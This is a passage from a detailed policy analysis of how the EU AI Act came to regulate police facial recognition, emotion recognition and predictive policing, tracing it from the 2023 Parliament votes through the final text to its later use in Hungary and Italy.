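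Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso described the 335 to 235 vote both as an endorsement of the ban and as the rejection of an EPP amendment. The vote was probably on the committees' own clause. HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023) lists a separate vote on amendments 220 to 223, which replaced the Commission's clause on live identification and deleted its three exceptions. Supporters of the ban would have voted for those amendments but against an EPP amendment.

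EDRi gave a different range for the majorities in the votes on biometric surveillance, from 38 to 94. The upper figure matches the vote on the recital, but the majorities of 32 on missing people and 100 on the ban fall outside the range. Either at least one of the counts is wrong or EDRi left some votes out.

The vote on missing people was close. If 17 members had changed sides, Parliament's position would have let police use live identification in such searches. The EPP had about 177 seats, so at least 90 of the 268 votes for the exception came from other groups. Support reached well beyond the EPP, as Schwab said in the debate.

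The ban on behaviour analysis failed by a similarly small margin and would have passed if 15 members had changed sides. Members of the liberal, socialist, green and left groups had proposed it, according to Patrick Breyer's *AI Act* (2023), but the majority on facial recognition did not extend to this ban.

Far fewer members supported the ban than the 499 who voted for the whole text. Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position and confirm ban* reports that Benifei told journalists most of the EPP had voted for the text after losing on the exceptions. He expected the EPP to be constructive in the trilogues, which began that same evening. The governments negotiating with Parliament knew from the vote counts that 268 members had been willing to accept at least one exception.

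## The December 2023 deal, its police exceptions and their use since

The last trilogue opened on Wednesday 6 December 2023 with a 22-hour session. By Friday the negotiators had provisionally settled the rules for large AI models but were still arguing about police use of AI, according to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions*. Parliament wanted a ban on remote biometric identification, and the Council wanted more freedom for law enforcement. The Council was willing to lengthen the list of prohibited practices but wanted to concede as little as possible on those related to security.

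Negotiators reached a deal shortly before midnight on 8 December. Parliament accepted exceptions to the ban on live identification, though EDRi's *EU AI Act* (2023) judged the conditions narrower than those member states had pushed for. According to *Human rights protections…with exceptions*, an analysis by the campaign organisation Access Now, pressure from member states also led Parliament to give up its ban on emotion recognition by police and migration authorities.

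Most of what is known about van Sparrentak's and Lagodinsky's part in the talks comes from their own group, Greens/EFA. The group wrote that its negotiators fought throughout for a complete ban on live identification, and that for recorded footage they first sought a ban and then very strict limits. It also took credit for the clauses that let member states adopt stricter rules.

Parliament lost one of its gains within weeks of the deal. The version it announced let police search recordings only for someone convicted or suspected of a serious crime. Spain, which chaired the talks for the Council, had promised that nothing substantive would change when officials turned the deal into legal wording. Governments, reportedly led by France, then got the serious-crime limit deleted, according to Reclaim Your Face's *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance*.

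### Live identification in the final Act

The final Article 5 bans live identification in public spaces only for law enforcement, as the Commission had proposed. Parliament's extension of the ban to everyone else is gone. Police may use the technology where they strictly need it to:

1. search for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
2. prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
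3. locate or identify someone suspected of an offence listed in Annex II, if national law sets a maximum sentence of at least four years for it.

Annex II lists 16 kinds of offence, half as many as the arrest-warrant list used in the 2021 proposal. The proposal also set the sentence threshold at three years. Fraud, product piracy and helping people to enter a country illegally are no longer listed. The remaining offences include murder, rape, armed robbery, drug trafficking and environmental crime. The exception for missing people is now wider, as the Commission's proposal covered only victims of crime, including missing children.

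The Act keeps the 2021 proposal's requirements for a national law permitting the use and for approval of each use by a court or an independent authority, and it adds others. Police must assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. If they start without approval in an urgent case, they must request it within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop at once and delete the data and results. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for, and may not make a decision with adverse legal effects for someone based on a match alone.

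Greens/EFA overstated the Act's safeguards when it said the conditions included "registration of each use in a public database". Police register the system rather than each use, in a section of the database that the public cannot see. They must also notify the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority (the regulator that enforces the Act) of each use. But Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act* quoted Douwe Korff, a professor of international law, who pointed out that the notification need not accompany the request for approval. The regulators may therefore hear of a search only after it has ended, and police can withhold sensitive operational data from them.

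### Recorded footage

The Act classes searches of recordings as high-risk rather than prohibiting them. Police looking for a known suspect or a convicted person need approval from a court or an administrative authority, and they can ask for it up to 48 hours after they start. They need no approval to identify an unknown suspect, provided the search rests on objective and verifiable facts linked to the offence.

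That exemption covers much ordinary police work. For example, if officers had a clear picture of the attacker in a stabbing on a railway platform but nobody recognised him or her, they could run the face through a database without asking a judge. Under Parliament's position, they might not have been allowed to do this even with a judge's approval.

The offence need not be serious. Police may not run untargeted searches with no link to an offence, but a genuine and foreseeable threat of one counts as a link. Reclaim Your Face called this "vague". Police must also record each use in the case file and report on their searches every year.

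### Emotions, traits and predictions

The ban on emotion recognition now covers only workplaces and education, with an exception for medical and safety purposes. Access Now feared that this exception would allow "aggression detection" software, which it said labels images of Black men as more aggressive than images of white men. Police lie detectors are legal but classed as high-risk systems.

The Act bans biometric categorisation that infers someone's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. It does not ban sorting people by sex or age. The ban also exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired images and, in a clumsily worded clause, some categorisation by police. Reclaim Your Face concluded that police could sort people in camera footage by skin colour. The wording allows that reading, although the recital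 gives hair and eye colour as examples and laws against discrimination still apply.

The Act bans the sale or use of software that predicts whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Software is legal if it supports a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. EDRi thought most predictive policing systems would escape the ban.

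### One station under four texts

Suppose police at a railway station are looking for a man who robbed a kiosk at gunpoint. They want to find him on the live cameras and search yesterday's footage for him. They also want software that picks out agitated travellers from their faces, and a map of likely crime spots based only on the dates and places of past offences. The table assumes that national law allows whatever the EU text permits and sets a maximum sentence for armed robbery that is long enough to qualify.

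| What police want to do | Commission's proposal, 2021 | Group's amendments, 2022 | Parliament's position, 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the robber live | Allowed with approval | Banned, on the likelier reading | Banned | Allowed with approval |
| Search yesterday's footage for him | Allowed as high-risk | Banned, unless amendment 1064 spared searches tied to one incident | Banned unless the robbery was linked to organised crime or another listed offence; then allowed with a court's approval | Allowed as high-risk; approval needed if police already know who he is |
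| Flag agitated travellers | Allowed as high-risk | Banned | Banned | Allowed as high-risk |
| Map likely crime spots | Allowed, apparently without special requirements | Banned | Probably allowed | Allowed, apparently without special requirements |

The final Act treats all four requests basically as the 2021 proposal did, with more conditions on the first two. The example understates what Parliament achieved, though, because it leaves out the bans that survived. Unlike the 2021 proposal, the Act prohibits an employer from using the same software to detect agitation in the kiosk's staff, and a company from building a face database by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet.

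### A historic milestone or a guidebook

The group's main complaint about live identification was the exception for suspects. It wrote that in 2021 alone, courts had issued European Arrest Warrants for more than 6,000 people suspected of the offences it covers. Breyer had made the same argument before the June 2023 vote, saying that police would always have a reason to scan because somebody is always wanted.

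The number shows that the exception is not rare, but police could not necessarily scan every station all year. Each approval has to specify where and when police may search and for whom, and a judge could ask why anyone expects a suspect wanted in Portugal to pass through Gdańsk. However, the Act sets no maximum duration and no limit on how many suspects police may search for at once, so how much scanning the exception allows depends on national laws and on how sceptical the judges are.

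Greens/EFA also regretted that police could search recordings over lesser crimes and use AI to judge who is telling the truth. It wrote that "some" were concerned that governments would treat the conditions as an "instruction manual", and that opposing live identification in principle would become harder once EU law had described an acceptable way of doing it. Breyer had warned in 2021 that the Commission's proposal would bring the technology to the whole EU. Access Now called the December deal "a guidebook" in reply to Commissioner Thierry Breton, who had defended it as a full ban with only three exceptions.

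Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Greens/EFA (2024) welcomed it the same day. Van Sparrentak called it "a historic milestone", and Lagodinsky called it a "quantum leap" but conceded that the protections against facial recognition "could have been more robust". The statement included no quote from Breyer and no count of the group's own votes. Lagodinsky said that the Act banned "certain instances" of predictive policing and claimed that the group had substantially improved the Commission's proposal on facial recognition. The shorter list of offences and the added conditions support that claim for live use.

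Campaigners outside Parliament were much harsher. Reclaim Your Face said the Act would leave the vast majority of dangerous practices legal and, for the first time in the EU, set conditions for using them. Amnesty International argued that no safeguards could prevent the harm, citing its research in New York, Hyderabad and the occupied Palestinian territories. It also criticised the failure to adopt the ban Parliament had wanted on exporting technologies that would be illegal inside the EU.

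Tudorache, for Parliament's negotiators, said the Act offered "strong safeguards" against abuses of technology by public authorities, and Benifei said that correct implementation would be key. After member states approved the text in February 2024, the Commission reminded them that they could adopt stricter rules on facial recognition, emotion recognition and categorisation. This was legally correct but offered the campaigners little reassurance, because the governments that could adopt stricter rules were largely those that had demanded the exceptions.

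### Hungary and the meaning of "live"

When Greens/EFA wrote its assessment in early 2024, no member state had a law introducing live face identification. France and Hamburg had begun to analyse people's behaviour in live camera footage, but that was a different technology, which Parliament had declined to ban.

The prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025. That month the Commission published guidelines on them, which show how it interprets the Act but do not bind courts. They define a delay as significant, at the latest, once the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them, so a match made while someone is still there counts as live. Under the guidelines, the prohibitions do not cover most crime prediction based purely on location, or shop software that looks for suspicious customers without tracking employees.

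A few weeks later, Hungary's parliament passed a law that banned Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Attending was a minor offence punishable by a fine, and Annex II lists nothing like it, so live matching of marchers would have been illegal under Article 5. It was less clear whether the matching would be live, because Hungarian police send still images to a forensic institute for comparison. On the Commission's reading, a comparison made during the march would probably count as live. Budapest Pride went ahead that June with a very large crowd, and police later said they would not penalise participants.

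Hungary's case is weak evidence for the fear that the Act would serve as an instruction manual for surveillance, since Hungary ignored the Act's conditions. It does support the older argument about chilling effects, because a government had told people that software might identify them at a demonstration. The size of the crowd suggests that many came anyway.

### Italy

Italy is the better test, because its government presented live identification as part of bringing national law into line with the AI Act. The Act did not require Italy to allow live identification. As recently as March 2026, the digital rights organisation Hermes Center (2026) wrote that searches of recorded footage were the only form of biometric identification usable in Italy.

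In 2021, Italy's data protection authority declared a police facial recognition system called Sari Real Time unlawful. The system would have compared passers-by with a database of up to 10,000 faces, and the authority said the system, as designed, could amount to indiscriminate mass surveillance, according to Biometric Update's *Real time facial recognition system deployment blocked by Italian data protection authority*. In 2025 the authority challenged facial recognition at football stadiums, and the interior ministry suspended it. IrpiMedia noted that the new decree could supply the legal basis the stadium system had lacked.

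The cabinet first examined the decree on 10 June 2026 and approved it on 4 August, according to noze's *Italian AI Act decrees*. Between those dates, a Commission spokesperson said that the Act prohibited live identification in public spaces "barring strictly limited exceptions", as Eunews (2026) reported. The governing parties disagreed, and opposition members walked out of the parliamentary committee that reviewed the text, according to Cinelli's *IA, riconoscimento facciale, la Camera* (2026). The approved version kept the basic scheme but added safeguards, including a ban on permanent biometric archives, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026).

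Article 8 of the decree allows live identification to prevent a specific, serious threat and to search for missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. Police may compare faces only with a database built for that purpose, which they must delete when the authorisation expires, according to Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026). An authorisation lasts up to 15 days, and a prosecutor can extend it by another 15, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition* explained. Cameras could thus scan a station for a month, whereas the Commission's own examples had suggested a few hours.

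The article leaves out the exception Greens/EFA feared most, the one for suspects. But the article's title limits its scope to prevention and searches for victims, so another part of the decree may cover live use in criminal investigations.

Article 8 lets the prosecutor alone give approval, which is contentious, although Sky TG24 and il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) described a double check by prosecutor and judge. Il Post noted that a judge normally grants comparable permissions, since the prosecutor is one side in a criminal case. The AI Act calls for approval by a "judicial authority", and Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021, in an Estonian case about phone records, that a prosecutor who directs an investigation is not independent enough to approve access to such data. A defence lawyer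 could make the same argument about facial recognition.

In urgent cases, police need only phone the prosecutor before they begin. They have 24 hours to request approval and the prosecutor has another 24 to decide, so an unapproved scan could run for two days. If the prosecutor refuses, police must delete the data, except for data "lawfully obtained on another legal basis". The data protection authority had asked the government to define that exception by law. The government left it vague, which reportedly helped delay the decree's publication into September. *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) reported on 1 October that the country had gone ahead.

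The fear of an instruction manual looks at least partly justified. Within three years of the deal, Italy's government used the law implementing the AI Act to permit live identification, which the country's regulator had stopped, under exceptions that largely follow the Act's wording. Without the Act, though, Italy might have passed a broader law, and the Commission would have had no Article 5 to cite against it. Italy also set stricter rules for recorded footage than the Act requires, as the negotiators had said states could. According to il Giornale, police may use facial recognition only after a crime and only to confirm the identity of someone they already suspect, and must delete stored images from squares, stadiums and marches after seven days. The Act would have let them search for an unknown suspect without approval.

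Greens/EFA said in 2024 that it would politically oppose any national plans for live identification, even if they complied with the Act, and that any law allowing it "should be contested in court". Breyer left Parliament that summer. Van Sparrentak stayed, and joined a call in Greens/EFA's *Protect women from AI nudifier apps* to enforce a later addition to Article 5 that bans AI "nudifier" apps from 2 December 2026.

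### The delay for recorded footage

The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The postponement appears to cover the rules on searching recordings, including the 48-hour approval and the annual reports, because they are among the duties for users of high-risk systems. It does not affect the prohibition on live identification in Article 5.

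The wait may be even longer for some police forces, because the Act as adopted gave public authorities until August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply, unless the design changed significantly before then. Until then, police who search recorded footage are bound mainly by national law and the EU's data protection rules for law enforcement, which require strict necessity for processing biometric data but do not restrict it to listed offences.
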